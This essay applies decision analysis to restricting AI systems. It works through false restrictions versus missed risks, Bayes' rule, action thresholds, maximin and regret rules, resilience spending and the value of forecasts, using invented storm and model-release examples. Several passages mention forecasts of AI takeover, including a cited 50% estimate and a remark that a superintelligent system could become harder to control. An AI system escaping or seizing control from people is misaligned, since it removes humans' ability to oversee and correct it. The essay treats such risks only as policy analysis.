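# The value of AI risk forecasts and the costs of unnecessary restriction

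## Two ways to be wrong about restricting an AI system

Forecasts of harm from artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how likely, how soon or how badly AI systems will hurt people. Researchers, companies and governments produce them, and advocates use them to argue for delaying, limiting or withdrawing particular systems. A forecast can be very valuable if it leads someone to prevent a disaster, but it can also do serious harm if it leads someone to hold back a system that would have helped many people and hurt nobody.

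Weather services and drug regulators have faced the same kind of choice for decades, and statisticians have worked out how to reason about it. The method is to estimate how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do. The same method applies to AI, but the estimates are less reliable because few of the feared harms have ever happened and much of the loss from a restriction is never recorded.

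### Kinds of restriction and kinds of forecast

A restriction is any measure meant to prevent harm by delaying, limiting, withdrawing or forbidding the development or use of an AI system. Five kinds come up most often.

- Delayed training: a developer postpones or pauses the computation that produces a new model, so everything people would have done with the model comes later too.
- Withheld release: the developer finishes the model but keeps it inside the company.
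- Limited access: some customers, say government agencies or vetted security firms, can use the model and everyone else cannot.
- Filters: the model stays on sale, but software blocks requests on certain subjects, such as growing dangerous viruses.
- Withdrawal by government order: a model already in use goes offline, as Claude Fable 5 did in June 2026 after a US export-control directive to its developer, Anthropic.

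The same week as that directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that the government should have the legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He published the essay with a legislative proposal on testing frontier models, the most capable ones.

An analyst has to choose a specific restriction before calculating anything. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, points out that the harm from intervening by mistake depends on the intervention. A filter that wrongly refuses a biology student's question wastes that student's afternoon, while a needless year's delay in training harms everyone who would have used the model.

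Forecasts vary as much as restrictions do. The broadest estimate the probability of catastrophe in general. According to *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024), most AI experts in one survey put the chance of human extinction or its equivalent at 10% or more. Regulators can't infer from such an estimate which system to restrict, or whether restricting it would help. Other forecasts predict when AI systems will gain a capability, such as improving themselves without human researchers. Gaining a capability doesn't in itself cause harm, so anyone using these forecasts still needs to estimate what would follow from it.

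The most useful forecast for a release decision is the probability of harm if a given model is released. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) gives an example. Suppose OpenAI makes a future model, GPT-7, generally available to developers before June 1, 2028, without stronger biosecurity safeguards. What is the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 1, 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause? The detail lets people agree afterwards on whether the event happened. Abaluck concedes that a decision also requires knowing how far each possible restriction would lower the probability.

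Many forecasts don't include a number, so they can't be used to calculate an expected cost. Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasters for decades, told a June 2026 panel that experts use phrases like "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80% (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

### The four outcomes

Whoever decides whether to restrict an AI system does not know whether the danger is real, which here means that the harm will occur unless someone restricts the system. They can restrict it or not, and the danger can be real or not, so there are four possible outcomes.

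| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | The restriction averts some or all of the harm, at a cost | False restriction: people bear the cost and gain no safety |
| Do not restrict | Missed risk: the harm occurs | People use the system and the harm does not occur |

A missed risk is a harm that occurs because nobody imposed a restriction. A false restriction is a restriction on a system that would not have caused the harm even without it. Statisticians call the first error a false negative and the second a false positive. Kaivanto calls them mistaken green-lighting and mistaken red-lighting. "False" describes only the outcome and does not imply that anyone was to blame.

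The table is a simplification, because harm comes in degrees and restricting is not automatically the safe choice. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, 2026) argues that measures against one AI risk can worsen another. In its example, keeping the strongest models for governments and trusted firms may make misuse by outsiders harder, but it also concentrates power in a few hands.

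Much public argument about AI counts one error and ignores the other. Kaivanto finds this in the competing definitions of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators may act against a threat before scientists are certain of it. The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment asks for cost-effective measures, so it counts the cost of a mistaken restriction. The harshest version ignores that cost and forbids an activity until evidence shows that it will do no damage. Some opponents of the principle take the opposite position, that innovation should go ahead by default and speculative harms are no reason to delay it. Kaivanto thinks the moderate forms of both positions are compatible because both require a full count of both errors. This seems right, though the two errors still have to be estimated.

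### Weighing the errors: a storm warning

An example with invented numbers shows how to weigh the two errors. A coastal town must decide whether to evacuate before a possible hurricane. Evacuating would cost $30 million in transport, shelter and lost trade. If the hurricane hits while people are still there, the deaths and injuries would amount to a loss of $200 million, all of which an evacuation would prevent. Damage to buildings would be the same either way, so it doesn't affect the decision.

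The expected loss of a choice is the sum of each possible result's cost multiplied by its probability. Suppose that one in ten past storms at this distance and heading struck the town. That 10% is the base rate, the probability of the harm before anyone hears the forecast. Staying has an expected loss of 0.10 × $200 million, or $20 million. Leaving costs $30 million whether or not the storm hits, so on the base rate alone, the town should stay.

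Now the weather service issues a warning. How much this should change the town's estimate of the risk depends on the service's record. Suppose the service warns of 90% of the storms that strike (its hit rate) and 30% of the storms that miss (its false-alarm rate). Out of 1,000 storms, 100 strike, and the service warns of 90 of them. It also warns of 270 of the 900 that miss. Of the 360 warnings, 90 come before a strike, so the probability of a strike after a warning is 90 ÷ 360, or 25%.

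This calculation is Bayes' rule, and its result is the updated probability:

updated probability = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [(hit rate × base rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

The service catches 90% of strikes, but the chance of a strike after a warning is far lower, and the two figures are easy to confuse. Harmless storms outnumber dangerous ones nine to one, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces many false warnings. The chance is lower still for rarer harms. If one storm in a hundred struck the town, a warning from the same service would raise the probability of a strike to only about 3%.

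At a 25% chance of a strike, staying has an expected loss of $50 million and leaving costs $30 million, so the town should leave. The absence of a warning is also informative, because only 10 of the 640 storms without a warning hit the town, about 1.6%, which lowers the expected loss from staying to roughly $3 million.

Whether to evacuate depends on what a strike would cost as well as how likely it is, so evacuating can be worth the expense even when the storm will probably miss. A training exercise in UCAR's *Forecasting* describes a hurricane with a 14% chance of hitting a community in 72 hours. One possible answer is to do nothing, since the storm has an 86% chance of missing. With the invented town's costs, a 14% chance puts the expected loss from staying at $28 million, almost the price of leaving.

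Some people reject expected loss as a yardstick when the probabilities are guesses. Tokson argues that policymakers who face a nontrivial but uncertain risk of catastrophe can use a "maximin" rule, choosing the option whose worst result is least bad without waiting for precise odds. The rule has obvious appeal when the worst result is extinction. But if the town followed it literally, it would evacuate for every storm, even those with a 1.6% chance of striking, spending $30 million each time to avoid an expected loss of $3 million. Tokson avoids this problem by limiting the rule to nontrivial risks, but deciding which risks are nontrivial still requires at least a rough judgement about probability.

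### Bad outcomes and bad decisions

A town that evacuates at every such warning will do so needlessly three times out of four. Evacuating is still the better policy, because over four warnings, leaving every time costs $120 million, while staying every time costs $200 million on average. Residents may well conclude that the mayor keeps getting it wrong, even though each needless evacuation was a good decision with a bad outcome.

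*Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* models the paths of Atlantic storms and finds that if officials tolerate at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a strike, at least 76% of evacuations will be false alarms. In some places the figure is over 90%.

The US National Weather Service has a similar tolerance in its official targets for tornado warnings, according to *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025). Warnings should cover at least 72% of a tornado's path on average, and up to 71% of warnings may prove false. That 71% is a share of all warnings, whereas the false-alarm rate in Bayes' rule is a share of all harmless cases, and the two can differ widely. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. After the tornadoes of spring 2011, including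 the one in Joplin, Missouri, the service's false alarms fell slightly, and so did its detection of tornadoes. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they cite research consistent with forecasters having started to demand stronger evidence before issuing a warning.

People still judge decisions by their results. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate a series of medical decisions. In one, a physician chose to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students had all the relevant information the physician had. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died.

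The earlier study of the heart case had only twenty students. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 people, each of whom read only one version of the story. The gap was wider, with ratings of 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count showed the bias.

Outcomes carry some legitimate information about a decision. Baron and Hershey acknowledge that an outcome can hint at what the decision maker knew, and the outcomes of many similar decisions help to correct the probabilities. A regulator whose last thirty restrictions all proved unnecessary should doubt the forecasts behind them, but a single unnecessary restriction is only weak evidence. With AI, however, the regulator may never learn which restrictions were unnecessary.

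### Why the two errors look so different afterwards

Weather services can count their false alarms because evacuating a town doesn't change whether the hurricane hits it. An AI restriction, however, usually removes the hazard itself. If a developer withholds a model for fear of biological misuse and no attack follows, the restriction may have stopped one, or it may be that nobody would have tried. The visible record is the same in both cases. Quiet Babylon's *Averting Disaster* makes the general point that an overblown response and a successful one have very similar symptoms.

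That blog post was about the year 2000 problem, the classic case. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, and engineers feared widespread failures when 1999 gave way to 2000. After a large repair effort, little went wrong at midnight. The most serious computer failure that Australia or New Zealand reported in the first hour was a bus ticket machine with the wrong date stamp. The agencies in charge credited the repairs. Sceptics thought the money had been wasted, and eWeek's *Some Perspective 5 Years After Y2K* dismisses the benefits that people later found in the effort as rationalisation.

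Comparison can sometimes show that a precaution was unnecessary, if similar places skipped it and came to no harm. No such comparison exists for a model that nobody has released anywhere. A forecast of what would happen if the model were released also can't be checked while the model is withheld. People then tend to rely on what they already believed.

The harm from a missed risk is also easier to see than the harm from an unnecessary restriction. A missed risk has victims, and investigators can trace the harm back to the person who allowed it. Some harm from a restriction is obvious too, since a firm that suddenly loses access to a model will complain, but much of it consists of treatments that nobody discovered and businesses that nobody started. Opponents of precautionary AI rules, writing in Communications of the ACM, compare this with drug approval. They blame the US Food and Drug Administration's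 delay over misoprostol, a drug for gastric ulcers, for up to 15,000 deaths that drew little notice. That figure comes from advocates and deserves caution, but the harm from a restriction can go unnoticed whether or not the figure is accurate.

Both camps tend to be too sure which way these pressures push an official. Fear of visible victims encourages officials to restrict too much. But a restriction that works earns little thanks, because the disaster it prevented never appears. After some quiet years it starts to look like waste, which encourages officials to lift it too early. Harvard Kennedy School reports that Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, would judge disaster policy by the harm avoided, so 4,000 deaths count as a success if the alternative was 100,000. This is also the right standard for a restriction, but it requires an estimate of what would have happened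 without one. If nobody released the AI system, that estimate comes mainly from the forecast that led to the restriction.

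## Setting the probability at which a restriction is worth its cost

In the storm example, the town should stay when the chance of a strike is 10% and leave when it is 25%. The break-even point is 15%, because 15% of the $200 million loss is $30 million, the cost of leaving. This is the action threshold, the probability of harm above which restricting has a lower expected loss than not restricting. A mayor who works it out before the storm season only has to compare each forecast with 15%.

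The town's sum is simple because an evacuation prevents all the deaths and injuries. AI restrictions usually leak: someone may steal a withheld model, or a competitor may release a similar one. The threshold therefore depends on three quantities:

- C, the cost of the restriction, which people bear whether or not the danger is real
- L, the loss if the harm occurs
- e, the effectiveness of the restriction, meaning the share of the expected harm that it prevents

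Let p be the probability of the harm if nobody restricts the system. Without a restriction, the expected loss is pL. With one, people pay C and still face whatever harm the restriction fails to prevent, so the expected loss is C + (1 − e)pL. The restriction is worth its cost when the second sum is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

p > C ÷ (e × L)

### The rule in weather forecasting

When a precaution works perfectly, e is 1 and the threshold is C ÷ L. Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces it to a 1922 paper by Ångström. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits Jack Thompson and Glenn Brier with showing in 1955 that the rule minimizes expense over a long run of decisions. Glahn (2004), their colleague at the US Weather Bureau, calls their 1955 paper and an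 earlier one by Thompson landmarks. Allan Murphy developed the model in the 1960s and 1970s, and Stephenson (2025) builds on it in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*.

Real thresholds tend to be low, because precautions are often cheap compared with what they protect. Richardson lists studies that put C ÷ L at 3% for drying raisins, 2% to 5% for orchards, 1% to 12% for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 12.5% for gritting winter roads. A 10% chance of damaging weather therefore justifies covering the raisins but not gritting the roads.

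A forecaster who announces only "yes" or "no" has therefore picked a threshold for everyone. Carter assumes that a "yes" means a probability above 50%, which would suit none of the users on Richardson's list. An expert who calls an AI model too dangerous to release, without giving a probability, does much the same, because the verdict combines a forecast with the expert's own judgement of C and L, which the regulator may not share.

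Meteorologists have also modelled protection that only partly works. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith add a compliance rate, the probability that people act on a warning. In their model, people who ignore a warning don't bear the cost of protection either, so a fixed compliance rate cancels out and the break-even point stays at C ÷ L. The threshold is higher for an AI restriction that only partly works, because law-abiding users lose the model even if attackers get another, so society bears all of C but gets only part of the protection.

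### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer has finished a new model, and a government agency can order a one-year delay of its general release. The risk is an attack that uses the model and does $500 billion of damage (L). The delay would cost the public $20 billion (C) and prevent 80% of the expected harm (e = 0.8). The base rate of the attack is 2% if the agency does nothing.

If the danger is real, the delay prevents $400 billion of harm on average. The delay costs $20 billion, so the threshold is $20 billion ÷ $400 billion, or 5%. The base rate is lower, so without a forecast the agency should allow the release. The expected loss is $10 billion if it allows the release and $22 billion if it delays, made up of the $20 billion cost and $2 billion of expected harm that the delay would not prevent.

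Delaying fifty models that each carry a one-in-fifty chance of a $500 billion attack would cost $1 trillion and prevent about $400 billion of damage, so releasing them can be justified even though it may sound reckless.

The threshold is proportional to C and inversely proportional to L and e, so a tenfold error in the estimated loss L changes the threshold by a factor of ten.

| Change to the example | Threshold |
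|---|---|
| No change | 5% |
| The delay costs $10 billion | 2.5% |
| The delay costs $40 billion | 10% |
| The attack does $100 billion of damage | 25% |
| The attack does $1 trillion of damage | 2.5% |
| The delay prevents all of the harm | 4% |
| The delay prevents 40% of the harm | 10% |
| The delay prevents 4% of the harm | 100% |

At the 2% base rate, the delay becomes worthwhile if it costs less than $8 billion or if the attack would do more than $1.25 trillion of damage. Making the delay more effective isn't enough, since even a delay that prevents all the harm has a threshold of 4%. A delay that prevents only 4% of the harm isn't worth $20 billion even if the attack is certain.

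L is an average over all the ways the attack could go, so a few extreme cases can account for most of it. Suppose nine attacks in ten do $100 billion of damage, while the tenth sets off failures in other systems and does $4.1 trillion. The average is $500 billion, but an agency that considered only the typical attack would set its threshold at 25%, five times too high.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, think such cascades are a serious possibility where AI systems connect to one another and to critical infrastructure. Damage multiplies as it spreads, while the costs of early safeguards often grow only by addition. They would let regulators act on interim test results, before anyone has established a precise probability. According to Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, US infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster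 than anyone can guard against the risks. If so, L is probably rising for this kind of failure.

### Estimating effectiveness

Someone who knows exactly how likely the harm is may still not know how much a given restriction would reduce it. Estimating that effect requires a causal comparison between what would happen with the restriction and what would happen without it.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the use of extinction probabilities in policy. A reader's comment beneath the essay uses an asteroid to illustrate a causal problem with such probabilities. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, people would probably try to deflect it, so the chance of an impact might be close to zero. It would be absurd to conclude that nobody needs to deflect it. The relevant probability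 is the chance of an impact if nobody acts.

Probabilities can still be useful for a single release decision, where the baseline is whatever would happen if the agency did not order the delay. The reader goes too far in concluding otherwise on the grounds that AI has no such baseline because developers make their systems controllable as an ordinary part of building a product. But forecasters do have to state whether their probability assumes a delay. Suppose the chance of the attack is 6% if the agency does nothing and 1.2% if it delays the model. A forecaster who expects a delay reports 1.2%. The agency sees a figure well below its 5% threshold, allows the release and unknowingly accepts a 6% risk. Kolt and colleagues discuss this kind of feedback, in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts, as "performative prediction".

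Some prominent forecasts state their conditions. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, gave a series of lectures in November 2026. According to the introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He considers the risk exceptionally high even under realistic policies. A probability for the scenario with realistic policies would show how much he expects them to reduce the risk together, but not how much each would contribute.

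To estimate e for a restriction, an analyst has to trace how the harm would happen and find the step that the restriction blocks. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which is sceptical of catastrophe forecasts, recommends this sort of scrutiny. Kapoor and Narayanan apply it to biological attacks in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. An attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information, and withholding a model mainly makes the information harder to get.

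A delay also prevents harm only until an equivalent model appears. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most. Suppose an equivalent appears four months into the agency's one-year delay, and the attack is equally likely in any month of that year. The delay then prevents at most a third of the harm, and the threshold rises from 5% to 12%.

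A restriction's effectiveness can even be negative. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, also by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that confining powerful AI to a few organisations creates single points of failure and might make a catastrophe more likely. If a restriction does make a catastrophe more likely, no probability of harm can justify it.

### When the stakes are extreme

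If the loss in the example were $500 trillion, roughly four years of the world's economic output, the threshold would fall to 0.005%, or one in 20,000. If the loss were infinite, the threshold would be zero, so any probability above zero would justify the delay. Some people treat human extinction as an almost unlimited loss because it would prevent the lives of everyone who might otherwise be born.

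Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of God's existence makes belief rational because disbelief risks an eternity in hell. They accept that policymakers rarely take infinities seriously, but their main worry is that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would seem to justify stopping AI development altogether. That decision would then depend on a probability estimated without a sound method.

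*AI as Normal Technology* argues that nobody can reliably estimate either the probabilities or the benefits that people lose through a restriction, and that it isn't even certain whether some policies would help or hurt. The essay also argues that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It is unclear how an analyst would quantify a violation of that principle.

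Tokson replies that the principle, applied consistently, would invalidate a large share of existing law. Governments already regulate in areas such as climate change and pandemics, where they have to guess some of the odds. He also argues that the AI estimates have some basis. A forecaster can break extinction into steps, such as the development of superhuman AI and its failure to share human goals, look for precedents for each step and multiply the probabilities. This is a reasonable way to structure a guess, but the errors multiply too. If the probabilities for three steps are each too high by a factor of three, the result is too high by a factor of 27.

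Pascal's wager concerns tiny probabilities. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, as many of the experts Tokson cites believe, it exceeds the 5% threshold in the example without any appeal to astronomical stakes. The disagreement is then about whether to believe such estimates. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that people who think the odds are unknowable can't also be confident in the essay's claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. This criticism is fair, though it isn't a reason to restrict AI development either.

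If the loss L is infinite, then whatever the odds of extinction, the cost of the restriction doesn't matter and the decision depends only on whether e is above or below zero. A delay would be justified if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion, and unjustified if it raised the chance by the same amount. Nobody can measure effects that small, so assuming an infinite loss doesn't help either side's case.

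Assigning the harm a large finite loss avoids this problem, although someone still has to justify the figure. Even if the loss is set at $500 trillion, delaying a model with a one-in-a-million chance of causing the harm would prevent an expected $0.4 billion of damage at a cost of $20 billion, so the agency should release it.

### Rules that ignore the probability

An agency that distrusts every available probability can use a rule that doesn't need one. Under Tokson's maximin rule, the agency considers only each option's worst result. Under minimax regret, it compares each result with the best one it could have obtained in the same circumstances. The difference is the regret, and the agency chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

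Suppose the delay in the example works by cutting the attack's damage by 80%, from $500 billion to $100 billion.

| | Loss if the danger is real | Loss if it is not | Expected loss at 2% | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 500 | 0 | 10 | 500 | 380 |
| Delay | 120 | 20 | 22 | 120 | 20 |

The $380 billion is the difference in loss between releasing and delaying when the danger is real. Expected loss favours release, while maximin and minimax regret both favour delay. These last two rules don't use the 2% probability, so they would still favour delay if the chance were two in a million. In this table, maximin gives the answer that expected loss would give if the attack were certain, and minimax regret gives the answer that expected loss would give if the chance were 50%. Maximin and minimax regret can therefore disagree. If the delay cost $250 billion, maximin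 would still favour it, because the worst-case loss would be $350 billion with the delay and $500 billion with release. Minimax regret would favour release, because an unnecessary delay would waste $250 billion, while a mistaken release would add only $150 billion to the loss.

The results also depend on what "80% effective" means. The delay might instead stop the attack completely four times out of five and do nothing the fifth time. The expected loss is the same, but the worst result of delaying is now $520 billion, the full damage plus the cost of the delay. Release is therefore now the better choice under maximin. The delay is still better under minimax regret, because its largest possible regret is $20 billion, compared with $480 billion for release.

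Tokson considers regulation justified under maximin if it reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk, but making the same catastrophe less likely does not improve the worst case. Delays and limits on access probably work mostly by making an attack less likely. Measures that limit the damage, such as vaccine stockpiles, fit maximin much better.

Minimising expected loss is easiest to defend when decisions recur often and the losses are affordable, because the errors average out. Carter notes that a business with little capital may want to protect itself even when the probability is below the threshold, since a run of losses could ruin it before the errors average out. In Stephenson's example, a hazard occurs on one day in 30, and protection costs a tenth of the loss. A forecaster should accept false alarms on about 8% of safe days to minimise the average loss, but on 23% to minimise the loss in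 an unusually bad month.

A government can take the same kind of extra care with AI and still use probabilities. If it judges that losing $500 billion in one disaster is twice as bad as losing the same amount in small sums over many years, it can double L, which halves the threshold to 2.5%.

Maximin makes most sense when the odds are unknown, the worst case is intolerable and the precaution imposes little burden. Minimax regret is more defensible for an official who has no credible odds but will have to answer for either mistake, because the rule also takes into account the harm of an unnecessary restriction. Neither rule is a good substitute for the threshold if the agency has some reason to believe its 2% estimate.

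### Measures that help even if the risk is small

An agency usually has other options besides releasing a model or delaying it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prefer policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Their main proposal is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and hospitals and power grids can test their own software for weaknesses. These precautions also work against attackers who don't use AI, so part of the spending is useful even if the AI forecast is wrong.

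Suppose the agency in the example can fund a resilience programme for $5 billion. The programme provides $3 billion of protection against ordinary hazards, so its net cost is $2 billion, and it would reduce the damage from the AI attack by 30%, or $150 billion. Its threshold probability is $2 billion ÷ $150 billion, or about 1.3%. At the 2% base rate, the programme is worth funding even though the delay is not. It lowers the expected loss from $10 billion to $9 billion, including its net cost.

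The programme also weakens the case for a delay. It leaves only $350 billion of damage to prevent, so the probability at which delaying the model is worth its cost rises from 5% to about 7%, assuming the delay still prevents 80% of the remaining damage. A country that neglects its defences therefore has more reason to restrict the model.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observed that many approaches to AI risk focus on limiting what systems can do or who can use them, and proposed a three-step cycle by which societies could adapt instead. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence and want to make it central to a broad portfolio that includes alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, but they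 expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would limit what restricting any one developer could achieve.

*AI as Normal Technology* describes several groups of resilience measures as "no regret" policies, including protecting the free press, increasing technical expertise in government, building early warning systems and protecting whistleblowers. The essay separates these from measures such as open model releases, which would help if AI develops like earlier technologies but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. It recommends pursuing those too, cautiously and with readiness to change course, though people who expect superintelligence soon are unlikely to agree.

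"No regret" slightly overstates the case even for the safer measures, because the invented programme still wastes $2 billion if the AI danger is not real. Resilience is also a vague term. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to societal resilience, but ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* collected views from more than 50 experts and found no agreed definition. An agency can calculate a threshold only for a particular measure with a cost and an effect, not for resilience in general.

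Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They also concede that resilience needs sustained funding and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government has been bad at providing.

Resilience helps less against a harm that society could not survive. DNA screening and better software security would make some routes to an AI takeover harder, but they would do little to repair the damage after a successful one. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to stop later if they need to. His probability estimate is 50%, well above the 5% that would justify a delay with the same burden and effectiveness as the one in the example.

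## Calculating what a forecast adds to the decision

The agency would release the model because the 2% chance of an attack is below the 5% threshold. Suppose an outside team offers to test the model before release and forecast whether the attack will happen. The forecast can help only if it might lead the agency to delay, because tests that can't change the decision prevent no damage and save no money.

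The value of information is how much it reduces the expected loss from a decision. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) showed how to calculate this value before anyone has paid for the information or knows what it will be. The calculation has four steps.

1. Find the choice with the lowest expected loss on the base rate alone, and write down that loss.
2. List every forecast that might arrive. For each one, work out how likely it is, update the probability of harm, and find the best choice and its expected loss.
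3. Average the losses from step 2, weighting each by the probability of the forecast.
4. Subtract that average from the loss in step 1.

In symbols, with a for the agency's choice and s for the forecast:

value of information = min over a of E[loss | a] − Σ P(s) × (min over a of E[loss | a, s])

The two terms differ only in whether the agency chooses before seeing the forecast (the first term) or after (the second). Choosing after lets it make a different choice for each forecast instead of one choice for all cases.

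### A perfect forecast

Suppose first that the team is never wrong. There is a 2% chance that it reports a danger. The agency then delays the model, which costs $20 billion, and still suffers $100 billion in damage, the fifth that the delay can't prevent. The total loss is $120 billion. The other 98% of the time, the agency releases the model and loses nothing. The expected loss is 0.02 × $120 billion, or $2.4 billion. Without the forecast it was $10 billion, so perfect information is worth $7.6 billion.

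The regret table gives the same answer more quickly. Without a forecast, the agency releases the model, which costs $380 billion more than delaying if the danger is real and nothing extra if it is not. The danger has a 2 percent chance of being real, so the expected regret is $7.6 billion. Raiffa and Schlaifer, who call regret "opportunity loss", prove that the value of perfect information always equals the expected regret of the best choice made without it.

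The agency can't buy a perfect forecast, but the figure is a ceiling on what any real forecast is worth for this decision. The agency can therefore turn down a $10 billion testing programme for this one decision without asking how good the tests are. *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) reprints a 1966 paper in which Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, imagines paying a clairvoyant to remove an uncertainty. He compares the clairvoyant to the Carnot engine, the ideal engine that engineers use as a benchmark for real ones.

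Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. With his abstract units converted into dollars, the company's cost of doing the work is equally likely to be anything from zero to $96 million, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from zero to $192 million. The company's best bid is $120 million, which gives an expected profit of $27 million. If a clairvoyant told the company its own cost, the expected profit would rise by only $1 million, compared with $27 million if the clairvoyant told it the lowest rival bid.

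Knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the company's own cost, although the bid's range is only twice as wide. A company that knows the rival bid can bid just below it whenever the contract looks profitable. A company that knows only its own cost can avoid a few bad contracts, but it still has to guess what bid would win the good ones. So the amount of uncertainty about a question is a poor guide to the value of answering it. Howard also finds that knowing both numbers adds $29 million, slightly more than the two separate gains combined.

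### An imperfect forecast

Now suppose the team makes mistakes. It warns about 80% of dangerous models (the hit rate) and 10% of the others (the false-alarm rate). For 1,000 models like this one, with a 2% base rate, its reports would look like this.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 16 | 98 | 114 | 14% |
| No warning | 4 | 882 | 886 | 0.45% |
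| All models | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 2% |

The team therefore gives a warning 11.4% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance of danger after a warning is 16 ÷ 114, or 14%. The agency can now work out its best choice after each report.

| | Expected loss if it releases | Expected loss if it delays | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a warning | $70.2 billion | $34.0 billion | Delay |
| After no warning | $2.3 billion | $20.5 billion | Release |

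The $34.0 billion consists of the $20 billion cost of the delay and a fifth of the $70.2 billion in expected damage. Weighting the better choice in each row by how often the report arrives gives

(0.114 × $34.0 billion) + (0.886 × $2.26 billion) = $3.88 billion + $2.00 billion = $5.88 billion

Without the forecast the expected loss was $10 billion, so the forecast is worth about $4.1 billion, or 54% of the value of perfect information.

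All of that value comes from the warnings. When the team gives no warning, the agency releases the model, as it would have done without the report. A warning changes the agency's decision and saves it about $36 billion on average.

As with the storm warnings, most of the team's warnings are false, since 98 of the 114 (86%) concern harmless models. The agency would order about seven delays for every dangerous model it caught. Together, these delays would cost roughly $143 billion, and the one justified delay would prevent $400 billion of damage.

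Raiffa and Schlaifer subtract the cost of a forecast to get its net gain. If the tests cost $100 million, the agency is still about $4 billion better off. Any loss from delaying the release to run the tests must be subtracted too. The gains and losses must be in the same unit, but it doesn't have to be money. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a clinic director who must decide whether to adopt a new drug and could test it further first. The director can count how many more future patients the tests would help cure, then subtract any cures lost, or add any gained, among the patients in the trial.

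### Where the value disappears

For an agency that would otherwise release the model, the whole calculation reduces to one line:

value = (hit rate × $7.6 billion) − (false-alarm rate × $19.6 billion)

The $7.6 billion is the value of catching every dangerous model, calculated as the 2% chance of danger multiplied by the $380 billion that a justified delay saves. The $19.6 billion is the cost of delaying every harmless model, or 98% of $20 billion. Each percentage point on the hit rate therefore adds $76 million, and each point on the false-alarm rate subtracts $196 million. The agency would gain more if the team cut its false-alarm rate by one point than if it raised its hit rate by two.

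With the hit rate fixed at 80%, the value falls quickly as false alarms increase.

| False-alarm rate | Chance of danger after a warning | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $6.1 billion |
| 5% | 25% | $5.1 billion |
| 10% | 14% | $4.1 billion |
| 20% | 7.5% | $2.2 billion |
| 30% | 5.2% | $0.2 billion |
| 40% | 3.9% | 0 |

The forecast's value reaches zero at a false-alarm rate of about 31%. Above that rate, a warning no longer raises the probability of an attack past the 5% threshold, so the agency releases the model whatever the team reports. The forecast still contains information, because even at a false-alarm rate of 40% a warning nearly doubles the chance of an attack, but that information doesn't change the agency's decision.

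More generally, the agency should act on a warning only if the hit rate is at least about 2.6 times the false-alarm rate. That number comes from the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A warning multiplies the odds by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The 2% base rate is odds of 1 to 49 and the 5% threshold is odds of 1 to 19, so the warning has to multiply the odds by at least 49 ÷ 19, or about 2.6. For a rarer danger with a base rate of 0.1%, the hit rate would have to be more than 50 times the false-alarm rate.

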